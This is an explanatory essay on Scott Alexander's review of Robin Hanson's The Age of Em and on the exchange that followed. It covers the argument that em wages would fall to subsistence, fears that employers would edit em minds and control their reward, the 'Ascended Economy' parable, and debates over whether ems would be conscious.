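# Scott Alexander's 2016 Review of The Age of Em and Robin Hanson's Reply

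## What is the em world, and what did Alexander and Hanson say about it?

Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) forecasts a society in which software copies of human minds do almost all the work. Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who had earlier worked as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA, wrote it partly to refute the common view that nobody can foresee the social effects of a disruptive technology. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Slate Star Codex, reviewed the book in May 2016. He recommended it highly but thought the future it describes could easily turn into something horrible. Hanson replied on the blog Overcoming Bias. The two disagree about what competition would do to minds that employers can copy and edit, and about whether a life spent almost entirely at work is a good one.

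### What an em is

"Em" is Hanson's short name for a brain emulation. The book's first chapter defines an em as the result of scanning a particular human brain closely enough to record the features of its cells and the connections between them, then building a computer model that processes signals in the same way. A good enough em responds to what it sees and hears very nearly as the original person would, so people could talk with it and persuade it to take a job.

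Engineers could copy a brain without knowing how it produces thought. Hanson assumes that brains will still be poorly understood when the first ems arrive, and that engineers will be able to make only small changes to them ("mind tweaks", comparable to the effects of psychiatric drugs). An em therefore starts out with a human psychology, including the memories, skills and tastes of its original. It can be proud or tired, and it can have friends, lovers and bosses. Most earlier writers on emulation asked whether it was possible, whether an em would be conscious, or whether it would be the same person as its original. Hanson mostly leaves those questions aside and asks how ems would live.

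Alexander (2016), in *Book Review*, identifies three differences between ems and biological humans, and most of the scenario follows from them. One is that ems have no natural body. They don't need food or medicine, never get sick, and can live in virtual worlds where a penthouse or a banquet costs almost nothing to create, though a minority operate robots.

Chemistry fixes the speed of a living brain, but an em's speed depends on how much computer hardware someone pays for. Hanson expects speeds from a million times slower than a human to a million times faster, with cost proportional to speed, and puts the typical em at about a thousand times human speed. Alexander calculates that an hour's hypersonic flight from New York to Los Angeles would feel like about forty days to that em, which is one reason Hanson expects ems to live in a few dense cities. The whole em era might last only a year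 or two by the calendar before something stranger replaced it, but it would feel like millennia to the ems. Running slowly would let a poor em retire. In Alexander's example, a year of computing at human speed costs $100 and an em has saved only $10. At a thousandth of human speed, the em would need ten cents a year, which its $10 would earn in a bond paying 1%. It could live on that interest indefinitely, though it would experience only about one week every twenty years.

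Ems can also be copied, and this is the difference from humans that overturns the labour market. Running a copy of an em's file on a spare computer creates a second em with the same past and abilities, and the two diverge from then on.

### From copying to near-subsistence wages

Skilled people are scarce today because each one takes decades to raise and train, and the best of them earn a premium. Alexander imagines Google with a thousand openings for programmers. It can find one very able and hard-working programmer and copy her a thousand times. Only one em has to learn the job, because every copy made afterwards already knows it. Factories can then produce skilled labour as fast as they produce machines. This is a large part of why Hanson expects the em economy to double about every month, while the industrial economy has taken about fifteen years.

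Em wages fall because adding a worker costs only as much as running another copy. If an em programmer earns three times the cost of running an em, anyone able to make another copy can profit by doing so, and the new copy competes for the same work. Copying stays profitable until wages fall close to the cost of the hardware, energy, cooling and space an em needs to exist, which is its subsistence wage. Economists call such wages Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued that population grows until living standards fall back to bare subsistence. Hanson regards living at subsistence as the normal condition of life, since most humans before the industrial era and almost all animals have lived that way. The wealth of the last two centuries depended on production growing faster than population, and a population that can copy itself in moments quickly removes that lead.

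This argument assumes that copies of different people compete for the same jobs. If technicians had scanned only one good programmer, all the copies could hold out together for high pay. Hanson estimates that by the time a thousand humans have become ems and compete for jobs, and a thousand useful mind tweaks are available, almost all wages will be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities.

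Two early reviewers doubted that wages would fall so far, and Hanson answered both in *4 Age of Em Web Reviews*. Neerav Kingsland, an education reformer, suggested that copying oneself might become taboo, as teenage pregnancy is. Hanson replied that wages would still fall if the taboo were broken only as often as the one against teenage pregnancy is. That seems right, because a single em who ignores the taboo can fill an entire trade with copies. The economist Peter St Onge put em wages at ten billion times subsistence, because running an em would be so cheap. Hanson thought that St Onge could not imagine how little one more worker might add to output. Low running costs would also make it easier to add more ems, not just easier for each em to live on its pay. A worldwide limit on copying would be a more serious way to avoid low wages. Hanson accepts that strong global coordination could do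 this, but thinks it would take a degree of surveillance that is hard to manage. His forecast of subsistence pay therefore applies to a lightly regulated world, which is the kind he usually assumes.

Copying also determines who the ems are. A firm that can copy anyone has little reason to copy the second-best candidate, so Hanson expects most ems to descend from the thousand or so humans best suited to em jobs. He compares them to Olympic medallists, billionaires and heads of state, and describes them as workaholics who love what they do. Copies of the same person form a "clan" and share a name. Alexander jokingly imagines a bar where the customer, the customer's friend and the bartender are all Elon Musk.

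Selection works on attitudes as well as talent. Most ems at any given time are "spurs", copies made for a task of perhaps an hour or a few hours and then deleted or retired to a much slower speed. Many people would call the deletion death, but Hanson's ems think of it as a stretch of time they won't remember. Alexander remarks that it hardly matters who is right, because at least some ems will take the relaxed view and volunteer, and the others will fall behind economically.

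An em on a subsistence wage is short of running time. It isn't hungry, cold or dirty, and may well live in a palace, because simulated scenery costs almost nothing. But every minute of experience uses hardware that somebody has to pay for, so a poor em can afford few hours when it isn't working. Hanson expects most ems to work hard for at least half of their waking hours, perhaps twelve hours per subjective day.

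A small margin above subsistence therefore matters a good deal. Peter McCluskey, an investor who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, asked in *Book review* (2016) whether wages would be 50% above subsistence or 1%. A comment beneath the review, apparently Hanson's, guesses that 10% is typical, with variation between individuals. That fits what Hanson wrote under his own name in *4 Age of Em Web Reviews*. He said there that he had left an estimate out of the book because he didn't feel he had a strong enough basis for one. He then guessed at the ratio of a 90th-percentile worker's productivity to a 10th-percentile worker's. It is about 2 in the United States today and about 5 in the developing world, and among ems it might be 1.1 or 1.2. That would leave the typical em roughly two hours a day to spend as it liked, much of which would probably go on competing for status, perhaps at work. Two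 hours is an eighth of a sixteen-hour waking day, which is close to the 10% guess. Both guesses were made after the book was published, and they are much tighter than its factor of four.

McCluskey also doubted that "poor" was the right word for ems. He argued that one could just as well call them rich people with high living expenses, and that no objective unit of value would prove either description false.

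### The exchange

Alexander and Hanson had argued about this future before the book existed. In *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland*, published on 13 July 2014, Alexander discussed a passage by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about digital minds in fierce competition with one another. He wrote that Hanson did not think such a world was necessarily so bad, and that he himself tended to think Hanson was crazy: "I have told him this, and we have argued about it." His reason was that competition, together with the power to edit minds, would remove everything that is not maximally productive, including love, family, art and hobbies. This objection was nearly two years old when Alexander reviewed the book, which gave him a far more detailed account of such a world to criticise.

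The review appeared on 28 May 2016, four days before the hardback's publication date of 1 June. In a note at the top, Alexander says he declined Hanson's offer to debate some of the points, mostly because he hates real-time debates. Hanson replied in a blog post instead, *Alexander on Age of Em*. Alexander's follow-up post, *Ascended Economy?*, expands on the bleakest idea in the review, an economy that keeps growing with no humans left in it, because many readers had questioned that idea. Hanson quotes only the review, and Alexander's follow-up does not mention Hanson's reply.

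Hanson returned to the matter once more in *Age of Em Criticism*, a June 2016 round-up of reviews. He answers Alexander's fear of a world without leisure in half a sentence, pointing to research cited in the book on how many breaks and vacations make workers most productive. He also mentions *What's Right in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, which the economist Bryan Caplan published on the day of the book's release, and notes that Caplan's second half was still to come. Econlib (2016) published it later that month.

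Hanson begins his main reply by saying of his book that Alexander "accepts pretty much all its claims within its main focus", which is what would happen if cheap ems were the next huge social change. He says they disagree about how likely that scenario is and how valuable the resulting civilization would be, two "auxiliary topics" on which Hanson claims less expertise.

Much of this is fair. Alexander retells the copying, the collapse of wages and the clans without objection. In Hanson's scenario, biological humans give up work and live off their investments, and Alexander even finds it plausible that they could survive such an economy for a while. But the sorting makes the two seem to agree more than they do. For example, Alexander distrusts Hanson's method. Hanson cites the engineer John Watkins, who in 1900 tried to describe society a century later, as a successful forecaster. Alexander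 went through Watkins's 28 predictions and judged only eight even somewhat correct.

More importantly, Alexander does not believe that ems would stay the recognizable people Hanson describes. He expects employers to drug and edit them until they are "effectively inhuman". That is a prediction about what would happen once cheap ems existed, which is the subject on which Hanson does claim expertise. Hanson treats it as a prediction later in the same reply, where he argues that workers who take breaks and form friendships get more done. Whether he is right is a question of fact, and someone could agree with him and still dislike the resulting world.

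### Ems or AI first

Hanson guessed that ems would be the first machines able to replace human workers wholesale, that they would arrive within roughly a century, and that AI built from scratch would by then be less than halfway to human-level ability. He had informally asked AI experts how far their own fields had come in twenty years, and they said 5 to 10% of the way. At that pace, reaching human-level ability would take 200 to 400 years in total.

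Alexander objected that Hanson held AI and ems to different standards of evidence. Hanson set aside published surveys in which AI researchers generally expected human-level AI in under fifty years, yet he relied on a few hopeful futurists for the arrival of ems and, as far as Alexander could tell, asked no neuroscientists. Hanson also cited a study of government funding and crop yields to show that more money would not speed AI up much. Alexander further argued from history that engineers usually get a machine to work before anyone understands the biology that does the same job. Cars do not have artificial muscles, and the Wright brothers' first plane did not flap its wings. Researchers in 2016 were still struggling to simulate a nematode, a worm with only a few neurons.

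Alexander was right that AI would come before ems. By late 2026, AI systems not based on brain scans can do a wide range of skilled mental work, and nobody has emulated a human brain. AI has not yet replaced human workers wholesale, which was Hanson's test, but it is well past the halfway mark, which he expected it not to reach. Ems may still arrive. If they do, they will have to compete with AI from the start, whereas Hanson's scenario needs a long period of high demand for em labour to pay for the copies.

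Whether an em world would be good is a separate question, and both men treated it as conditional on such a world coming about. In *Ascended Economy?* Alexander says he does not expect the future to look like this, because superintelligent AI will probably come first, and then asks what would follow if Hanson's assumptions held. The likelihood of a society affects how urgently anyone should worry about it, but not whether its members' lives would go well. Hanson's poor guess about AI counts against him as a forecaster of dates. But his account of em wages depends on minds being cheap to copy, whenever that happens, and Alexander's fear depends on their also being cheap to edit.

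## Would competition take leisure, love and idle thought out of em minds?

Alexander argues that competition would take leisure, love and idle thought out of em minds, and he starts from premises Hanson largely shares. *Book Review* compares tweaking a mind to changing a web page's background colour without knowing how to write a web page. In both cases, enough prodding turns up something that works. Alexander expects tweaks to be stronger and more precise than psychiatric drugs, because a pill acts on the whole body while a tweak could target one small region of the brain, and an em has no heart or liver to damage.

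Editing would then improve quickly. Today it is hard to experiment on a living human brain without killing the person, and governments would stop most people who tried. An em laboratory could run a randomized trial on thousands of copies of the same person and reload any copy that died. A reader commenting on Hanson's post *My Caplan Turing Test* adds that researchers could reverse a change that went wrong and try again, which is much harder with animals. It is hard to believe that tweaks would stay as small as Hanson assumes, since fast em neuroscientists would have thousands of years to study the brain and as many subjects as they could afford to run.

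Most people would presumably refuse to let an employer edit out their daydreams or their capacity for love, but if one person in a hundred agrees, employers can copy that person and ignore the rest. Alexander borrows this argument from Hanson's account of who volunteers to be a spur. At near-subsistence pay, a worker who produces a little less than an edited rival may not be able to pay for its own hardware. Any edit that raises output should therefore spread, but Hanson and Alexander disagree about which edits would raise it.

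### Sex, stimulants and the reward switch

The first of Alexander's three cases comes from Hanson, who writes in the book that ems "may try to suppress sexuality" with tweaks that work like castration, perhaps with an on-off switch, because sex takes time and ems don't need it to reproduce. He thinks it possible that a tweak could greatly reduce the desire for sex and intimate partnership without lowering productivity, and that many of the most productive ems would accept it. Alexander expects such a tweak within "about ten minutes" of the first ems' arrival, and points out that a high enough dose of the antidepressant Paxil can already suppress sexual desire.

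His second case is stimulants such as Adderall and modafinil, which help people concentrate but can be addictive and bad for the health. Those drawbacks would matter little for a mind with a backup copy and no body. Engineers could also apply the effect only to the brain regions that need it, and switch it off at will. Alexander sees no reason for an employer not to dose every worker all the time. He mentions a song by Zack Davis about an em who drafts contracts and begins to wonder about philosophy on the job. In Alexander's version, the employer would raise this em's dose instead of deleting it, and its mind could no longer drift.

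The third case is wireheading, a word that Alexander says appears nowhere in Hanson's book. Stimulating the brain's reward system now takes expensive surgery, but for an em it would take a line of code. Alexander says that if ems controlled their own reward, questions about leisure would become irrelevant, since they could feel good whatever they were doing. But ems probably wouldn't keep that control under competition. An em that could reward itself at will would have little reason to work and would soon run out of money for hardware. Reward that depends on output is much more useful to a firm, so employers would have a motive to control it themselves.

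Alexander considers that arrangement worse than slavery. A slave's owner controls the slave's body, but the slave can still hate the work, think about something else and want to be free. An employer who controlled a worker's reward and also used stimulants could produce someone who never thinks about anything except the task, never wants to, and so would not object even privately.

The switch also weakens two of Hanson's three reasons for expecting little slavery among ems. He argues that the em world would probably have strong rule of law, that slaves are less productive than free workers, and that there is little to gain from enslaving someone who will work for subsistence pay anyway. But slaves are unproductive largely because they are badly motivated, and the switch would motivate them. Their extra effort would benefit the employer even if there were no wages left to save.

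### Hanson's defence of human traits

Hanson replies that Alexander has too little respect for the way human minds already work. He argues in *Alexander on Age of Em* that behaviours and parts of the brain exist because they helped our ancestors compete, so it makes more sense to "repair, reform, and repurpose them" than to throw most of them out. His example is Alexander, who holds a demanding job and also writes long, careful essays. Hanson doubts that drugs to suppress sex and daydreaming would make Alexander much more productive, and thinks many copies of him, almost exactly as he is, would be in demand in an em economy.

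This is a good reason for engineers to be careful, but it doesn't show that a trait that was once useful still is. Hanson concedes this about pain in *The Future of Slavery*, where he notes that people can live long, productive lives and raise children while suffering a great deal, and infers that human pain signals are badly adapted to modern conditions. He adds that we should expect this sometimes, given how much the world has changed. An em's world would have changed far more, so his general argument needs to be supported with examples of particular traits, and he offers four.

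He begins with breaks, which he says bring "robust productivity gains" that don't seem to depend much on motivation. Later research offers much firmer evidence that short breaks make people feel better than that they make people work better. *Give me a break!*, a 2022 meta-analysis, pooled experiments on micro-breaks, or short pauses between or during tasks. People who took them felt more vigorous and less tired, each by about a third of a standard deviation. Their performance improved by only 0.16 of a standard deviation across 15 studies, with a confidence interval from -0.04 to 0.37, so the true average effect could be zero. Longer rests may do more, and people certainly need sleep.

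Hanson also says that a wandering mind detracts from the immediate task but helps a worker notice hidden problems and opportunities. Experiments support both claims, the first more strongly. Shelat and Schooler, in *The Costs and Benefits of Mind-Wandering* (2026), review studies in which researchers interrupt people at a task and ask what they are thinking about. People whose minds have wandered miss more targets, respond more slowly and remember less of what was in front of them. But in one experiment where targets appeared in a partly predictable order, people whose accuracy dropped while their minds wandered were better at picking up the hidden pattern. Other studies link better memory for material to mind-wandering after learning it.

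Studies disagree about whether mind wandering helps creativity. *Balancing spontaneous and controlled thought* (2026) describes an influential experiment on divergent thinking, which means producing many different answers to an open-ended question. People who did an easy task during a break improved more afterwards than people who did a hard task, had no task or took no break, and they also reported more wandering thoughts. But *The Role of Mind Wandering During Incubation* (2025) notes considerable variability in the results on divergent thinking, and says that researchers have largely neglected problems with a single right answer. The influential experiment also studied wandering during a break, so it provides little evidence about whether an employer would benefit from letting minds drift on the job.

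Hanson's third example is relationships at work. He says workers who attend only to their immediate tasks often lose out to those who build relationships and handle office politics. That is true of individual careers, but two rivals for a promotion can spend hours on politics only for their efforts to cancel out. Hanson expects em firms to copy whole teams that work well (Caplan quotes this passage of the book in *Hanson's Predictions*, on Bet On It). Competition between copied teams would reward trust and give firms a reason to edit out the scheming.

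Hanson's reply spends only one sentence on love and sex, saying they can be very helpful in forming and maintaining relations. This seems inconsistent with his own suggestion that a tweak might reduce both without lowering output. If a team needs strong bonds, friendship might be enough. An edit that kept friendship and removed desire would even count as repairing and repurposing a human trait. Hanson's formula protects whatever function a trait serves, but Alexander worries about losing the trait itself.

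Hanson offers no assurance about the long term and accepts that it is reasonable to worry about what will be lost. He says only that he can't see thoughtless workers being the most productive in the early em era, the period his book covers.

Hanson doesn't answer the point about wireheading in this post, and his defence of useful traits doesn't cover it. An employer with a reward switch could leave a worker's skills, friendships and curiosity intact and change only what the worker uses them for. A better answer might start from Hanson's later reading on slavery, where he notes that workers often know more about the details of a job than their supervisors do. An employer can reward only what it can observe, so a worker who cared only about the switch would learn to produce whatever set it off, which in a complicated job may not be good work. Employers could therefore rely on the switch less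 in complicated jobs than in jobs where the results are easy to check.

### Rest without leisure

Even if ems still need rest, they may not get much. In the book, Hanson cites research suggesting that mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1% a minute and that rest restores about 1% a minute. An hour's work therefore lowers performance by about 6%, which six minutes of rest restores. At these rates, a worker needs to rest for one minute in eleven, or about 65 minutes in a twelve-hour day.

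Hanson uses those figures to explain why many spurs would last about an hour. A spur copied from a rested em can finish its task and stop before it needs a break. If performance falls at a constant rate, the spur averages 97% of its best over the hour. An em that works for an hour and then rests for six minutes averages 88% over the 66 minutes, and its hardware costs money while it rests. Ignoring the cost of handing over the task, an employer gets 10% more work from the same computing by replacing the tired em with a fresh copy.

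As an extreme example, Alexander imagines an em surgeon who performs five operations a day and doesn't need to remember one day's work on the next. The surgeon sleeps well for one night, and the hospital saves a copy. Whenever the working copy gets tired, it finishes its operation, and the hospital deletes it and loads the rested one, so one night's sleep is enough for an unlimited number of operations.

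Holidays work the same way. One em, the "trunk", goes on holiday every day. Each morning the company makes a thousand copies of it, works them for twenty-four hours and deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of constant holidays and starts work in a good mood, but at any moment 99.9% of the company's ems are working. These workers could love travel, remember it fondly and have all the other human traits Hanson defends, and still spend almost no time at leisure.

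Alexander mentions a kinder option, in which an em speeds up a thousandfold, actually experiences a week's holiday, and is back at work in about ten minutes. But the holiday uses as much computing as a week at normal speed, so the employer saves calendar time but no money. When hardware is the main expense, the thousand copies are cheaper.

Reloading doesn't work for jobs in which a worker has to remember earlier work. In reply to a reader's comment on Caplan's Econlib review, Hanson pointed out that in many jobs workers learn useful things over time about customers, tools and suppliers. A manager who was reloaded from the same saved file every night would never get to know the staff. Ems in such jobs need real sleep and breaks, so Hanson's defence of rest holds for them. But most ems would be spurs, so his defence applies only to a minority.

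The research on mind-wandering supports the same conclusion. Its benefit to long-term memory is useless to a copy that will be gone within the hour, while the missed targets and slow responses that come with it hurt the copy's employer immediately. Alexander's stimulants would therefore suit a spur much better than the em it was copied from.

A comment beneath Hanson's reply makes a further objection, about hardware. If someone edits one em to do the same work with 10% less computing, its copies could take over an entire industry. Suppose each copy paid 5% of its wages to the researchers who designed the edit. They would collect 5% of the industry's wages until somebody found a better edit, which would attract many others to the search. If ordinary ems earn 10% more than they cost to run, which is about what Hanson guessed, edited ems with the same margin could work for 99% of an ordinary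 em's running costs, before any licence fee. The ordinary em couldn't match that even by giving up all its free time. So a human trait has to be worth more than the computing it uses, and Hanson's reply doesn't show that daydreaming or desire would be.

### Would employers choose docile people?

Caplan made a similar forecast without assuming that em minds would be edited. In his review, he asked why employers, free to copy anyone, wouldn't pick the most "robot-like" humans, meaning humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. Caplan (2016) later argued that most people would not regard ems as human, so neither law nor sympathy would protect them. Humans would decide which brains to copy and what conditions the copies woke up in. They could choose docile people, run a few dozen copies under threat of death to find out how much each could do, and then demand that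 much from every other copy on pain of torture. Most ems would effectively be slaves, "with little human personality". Caplan, who doubts that ems would be conscious, considers this a great outcome for humans.

The disagreement affects much of Hanson's book. Caplan checked five randomly chosen pages and judged Hanson about 80% wrong, partly because robot-like ems would have no reason to form clans or make excuses. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson reviewed the same verdicts, set aside four that he thought confused or beside the point, and counted 12 disagreements out of 19. Half of those 12 came from Caplan's assumption about docility.

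Hanson accepts that ems would be somewhat more submissive and hard-working than people today. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, he notes that men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and were still recognizably like us. He agrees with Caplan that competition would favor the most productive combination of people, tweaks and training. But the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots, and he found no research suggesting that robot-like workers do best in modern jobs. He argues that docility is a poor fit for work that calls for creativity, careful thought or initiative. It also tends to go with neuroticism, and neurotic people are less productive.

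Hanson says threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine physical labour. Historically, owners who needed skill or care from their slaves tended to give them more discretion and let them keep some of what they earned. Caplan replied on Econlib that research on motivation covers workers who are free to quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists couldn't quit, and they built a bomb quickly in fear of their lives. He also argued that past slave owners held back from harsher threats because they didn't know how much each slave could produce. An owner who threatened to execute everyone below the 90th percentile would have to kill nine slaves in ten, but em owners could learn exactly what to demand by running tests on copies.

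McCluskey doubted in a comment that owners would know so much. A human who checked on ordinary ems once a day would see them once every three or four of their years, and slavery had not worked well in the past when owners were so remote. Em managers could watch more closely, but he expected them to sympathise with their workers as human managers do. A commenter on Overcoming Bias rejected the idea that docile ems would be favoured because they ask for less pay, arguing that near subsistence every em takes the market wage or doesn't exist, so a bolder worker has nothing extra to ask for.

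Hanson has the better evidence here, since Caplan relies mainly on one Soviet example. But his evidence describes typical people, and em employers would choose exceptional ones. Even if docile people are more neurotic on average, a firm needs to find only one who is brilliant, calm and obedient. Hanson grants the equivalent point about slavery, that where the law allowed it, copies of a single enslaved em could fill every job where slavery was profitable. He replies that most em jobs would be too complex for total control to be efficient. That is plausible for ems who negotiate, manage and invent over many years, but less so for a copy that lives for an hour to do one task.

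## Would the workers be conscious, and would the economy serve anyone?

Alexander thinks the pressure that would make employers edit their workers could end in an economy with no people in it. He calls this the Ascended Economy and bases it on his reading of the philosopher Nick Land, though he says he may have misread him. As Alexander understands him, Land treats the economy as something that acquires a will of its own. Alexander regards the result as a dystopia, though he doesn't think Land does.

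### The battery company

*Book Review* illustrates the idea with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor believes that technology can improve human life, its workers want to support their families, and its chief executive wants a very big yacht. The final customer is a mother who buys a car to take her child to soccer practice. The company exists to make a profit, but everyone connected with it wants the profit for some other reason.

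The company then replaces its workers with robots, its inventor with an algorithm that improves battery designs, and its chief executive with a superintelligent program. Each change makes business sense. Only the shareholders and customers still want anything besides growth, and Alexander removes them next. Banks that lend to increase their own value replace shareholders who want yachts, and the company now makes batteries for trucks that carry raw materials. Finally, he imagines that every company has changed in the same way. Algorithms lend to other algorithms, which build mines, roads and factories for one another. Such an economy could grow quickly and even spread to other planets, but Alexander calls it "utterly pointless". He compares it to a strategy game in which players mine resources to build weapons, then use the weapons to conquer territory where they can mine more.

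Alexander places ems partway between today's economy and the Ascended Economy. They have already lost their biological bodies and the ordinary ability to have children. His spectrum runs from ems with leisure to ems without it, and then to ems whose desires, attention and rewards their employers have edited. He sees "almost no interesting difference" between that last stage and the Ascended Economy. Some of the workers would still look vaguely human, but they would think no differently from the machines and produce the same results.

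The spectrum conflates two losses that can occur separately. The battery company no longer has anyone who wants something from it, while an edited em might lose its inner life. A fully automated factory that makes cheap cars for families serves people without having any conscious workers. An economy of ems could be useless to biological humans and still have plenty of customers, because ems buy running time and have their own reasons for wanting it.

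### Could an economy run with nobody to serve?

Many readers doubted the parable, and in *Ascended Economy?* Alexander partly agrees with them. He repeats the parable almost word for word, but drops the review's sentence saying that no humans were left because keeping them was inefficient. He then asks how an economy could come to serve nobody.

Alexander starts by imagining two companies. One uses steel to make mining robots, which it sells for money or for cheap enough steel. The other uses mining robots to produce steel, which it sells for money or for cheap enough robots. They could keep trading until they had filled the universe with steel and robots, even if no one else wanted either. He doesn't know whether a whole self-sustaining economy could form a closed loop like this.

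The history of companies suggests that a closed loop of companies serving no humans wouldn't arise on purpose. The first companies have to sell to humans because there are no other buyers. Later companies supply those companies or their suppliers, so every chain of sales leads back to a person. Ownership works the same way, because humans invest in the first company and so indirectly own whatever it invests in, though Alexander adds "is this right?" A rich person could pay to set up a closed loop but would have little reason to. A philanthropist might endow an automated charity to promote mathematics research permanently, but it would influence the economy only in proportion to its money, which is 0.1% of the total in Alexander's example.

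The remaining possibility is that the economy stops serving anyone by accident. Alexander mentions two bidding algorithms that together raised the price of a book on fly genetics to more than $20 million. He also imagines a hundred layers of companies between a mine and the final customer, each slightly wrong about what the next one wants, so that the mine serves nobody's wishes. People were already considering spending millions of dollars on floating platforms halfway between New York and London to profit from tiny delays in financial signals, and he isn't sure whose needs that serves.

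Once a loop began, it might also outgrow the companies around it. Suppose two automated companies of equal size each earn enough to double every month, and one pays a tenth of its profits to human owners who spend the money. That company grows by 90% a month and the other by 100%. After a year, the company that pays nobody is about 1.85 times as large as the one with human owners. Human owners could prevent this by reinvesting everything, but then they would get nothing from their companies except a larger claim on future profits.

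A more recent critic of the parable doubts that anyone has a good reason to automate consumption, since consumption is the purpose of production. The critic says that when part of an economy starts to serve only itself, it usually collapses, and people call it a bubble. Many small bubbles would probably burst before they could merge into one that covered the whole economy. This is a reasonable objection to a loop that depends on outside investors, who can lose confidence and withdraw their money. It is weaker against the steel and robot companies, which have no such investors and can continue as long as they have ore and energy.

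### What Alexander says about consciousness

The fear that nobody would be conscious in such a world predates the review. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom imagined a technologically advanced society with no conscious beings or anything else whose welfare mattered morally, which he called "a Disneyland with no children". Alexander discussed the passage that year in *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland*, where he took Bostrom to be worrying that competition might remove consciousness as well as love and art.

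Alexander's post goes much further than ems, imagining economic agents so small and fast that they act almost entirely on reflex. He says any agent that gave up income for a principle would soon go extinct. From outside, their activity would look like a strange new kind of physics. He finds "a very faint glimmer of hope" in the patterns this activity might form. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow a few simple rules, can produce patterns that copy themselves. Similar patterns in the economy might evolve and eventually become intelligent, and these would be the children of the title. Alexander warns that the post descends into "total crackpottery".

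The review is more careful. Alexander writes of fully edited workers, "I'm not even sure what it would mean for the ems to be conscious". His reason is that they would do nothing interesting with their consciousness. He doesn't say they would have none. His remarks fit at least three kinds of worker, whose lives would differ greatly in value.

An em might have no experience at all, as in Bostrom's image, and then its life couldn't feel good or bad. Or it might have experience that plays no interesting part in what it does. It would see the contract in front of it and perhaps feel effort or satisfaction, but never think about anything else. This second possibility is the closest to Alexander's words, since an em must be conscious to waste its consciousness. An em might also feel permanent artificial pleasure through wireheading. Alexander says that liberal use of wireheading would produce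 a "lite version" of a world converted to hedonium, hypothetical matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible.

Being focused only on work doesn't make a mind unconscious. A surgeon absorbed in an operation is still aware, and someone in severe pain may be unable to think about anything else because the experience is so strong. A stimulant that keeps a worker's attention on a task limits what the worker experiences, but that is no reason to think the experience has stopped. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson says that Alexander can't see people focused on their work as conscious, as part of a broader charge that he values only leisure. Hanson's claim goes further than what Alexander wrote. Still, Alexander gives no argument that a mind focused only on work would lack consciousness. He would have to show that the edits remove whatever makes a brain conscious.

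### Would an em feel anything to begin with?

Hanson's book doesn't address whether emulations would be conscious, but he answers the question in *Feels Data Is In*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He starts from the fact that people say they feel things and remember having felt them. Signals between brain cells seem to explain both. An emulation that preserved this signaling would say and remember the same things in the same situations. Video game characters also say they feel things, but their lines are scripted and don't respond flexibly to what happens.

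Hanson expects researchers to learn much more about which systems can talk flexibly about their feelings, but nothing more about which really feel, because he thinks no signal carries that information, even from one half of a brain to the other. He therefore prefers the simplest assumption, that either everything feels or nothing does. Since he takes himself to feel, he leans towards the view that "pretty much everything feels something". In his view, complex, self-aware things are aware of complex feelings, while other things may not know that they feel, and their feelings may not be very interesting.

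In *Once More, With Feeling*, Hanson applies the same reasoning to philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that are physically identical to people but feel nothing. We learn about something by interacting with it. If feeling had no effect on behaviour, nobody could learn whether anyone felt, and someone who felt nothing would still claim, just as confidently, to have feelings. Hanson concludes, with the physicist Sean Carroll, that zombies are inconceivable, because "consciousness" is a way of talking about what certain physical systems do. This fits awkwardly with the idea that nearly everything feels, since most things do nothing that people would ordinarily call conscious. But either view implies that an em is about as conscious as the person it was copied from.

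Caplan replied on Econlib in August 2016 that any evaluation of the em world depends on whether ems are conscious. If they only simulate feelings, he argued, sacrificing human welfare for theirs is nonsense. People observe only their own thoughts and have to infer everyone else's, and Caplan considered words alone poor evidence. He thought it too simple to call anything that quacks a duck when the world is "already full of duck calls". *War and Peace* expresses more complex feelings than most people do, yet nobody thinks the book is conscious. Almost everyone thinks a mouse is conscious, though it expresses very little, and a monk who takes a vow of silence still thinks.

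Caplan's examples are a good objection to judging consciousness by words alone, but an emulation is supposed to reproduce the process behind the words as well. A reader of Hanson's post compares a program that prints "2+2=4" with one that adds the numbers. Both give the same output, but their code is different. One of Caplan's readers asks when a person would lose consciousness if engineers replaced the brain with an emulation one neuron at a time. Another defends Caplan with an example from the philosopher Ned Block, in which everyone in China copies the activity of a brain by pushing buttons in response to radio signals. It seems strange that this would create a mind, but a brain cell doesn't understand anything either, so Caplan still needs to explain what cells have that the people with buttons lack.

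*The Evidence for AI Consciousness, Today* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives Hanson some support. It says that most leading theories of consciousness are about how a system processes information and not only about its biological material, though the question isn't fully settled.

Caplan was right that the evaluation depends on whether ems are conscious. In an exchange on Econlib (2016), he asked Hanson to score possible futures from 0 to 10. Hanson gave 2 to a future in which humans never develop AI and eventually go extinct naturally. He gave 5 to one that reaches the em stage, and 4.9 if biological humans die out a year later. These scores only make sense if ems have lives that matter. Caplan said that the extinction of biological humans would be the worst thing that had ever happened, and that no number of ems would make up for it. Hanson answered that a tenth of a point is an enormous harm if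 the whole future is enormously valuable. He also mocked Caplan for tying moral value to atoms with eight protons (oxygen), which was unfair because Caplan's argument was about what we can infer from behaviour.

In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Caplan said the book takes this for granted by calling ems our "descendants" and saying very little about biological humans. Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that he described ems with ordinary words for people because the alternatives were unreadable, and that little happens to biological humans in the em era. In his rejoinder, Caplan noted that biological humans become fabulously rich almost overnight, which would surely affect their families, politics and religion.

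Most people might side with Hanson once they had met an em, whether or not he is right. In *How Conscious Is Your Robot?*, Caplan discusses an earlier survey in which people compared the minds of thirteen characters. The robot scored almost zero on a scale of experience that included pain and pleasure. Hanson thought ems would score much higher because they would be more articulate and expressive than most humans, and according to Econlib (2017) he proposed a bet on it. Mark Bahner, a commenter there, expected human-like programs to always be rare because customers would want ones that never get distracted, jealous or sleepy. If Bahner is right, customers would rarely buy the programs they would most readily believe to have minds.

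### Would competition remove experience?

The case for consciousness is strongest for a newly scanned em, because it repeats what a human brain does. The case weakens with every edit that changes that process, and it never applied to the algorithms that run the battery company. Whether competition would make a conscious em unconscious depends on what experience does and how many resources it uses.

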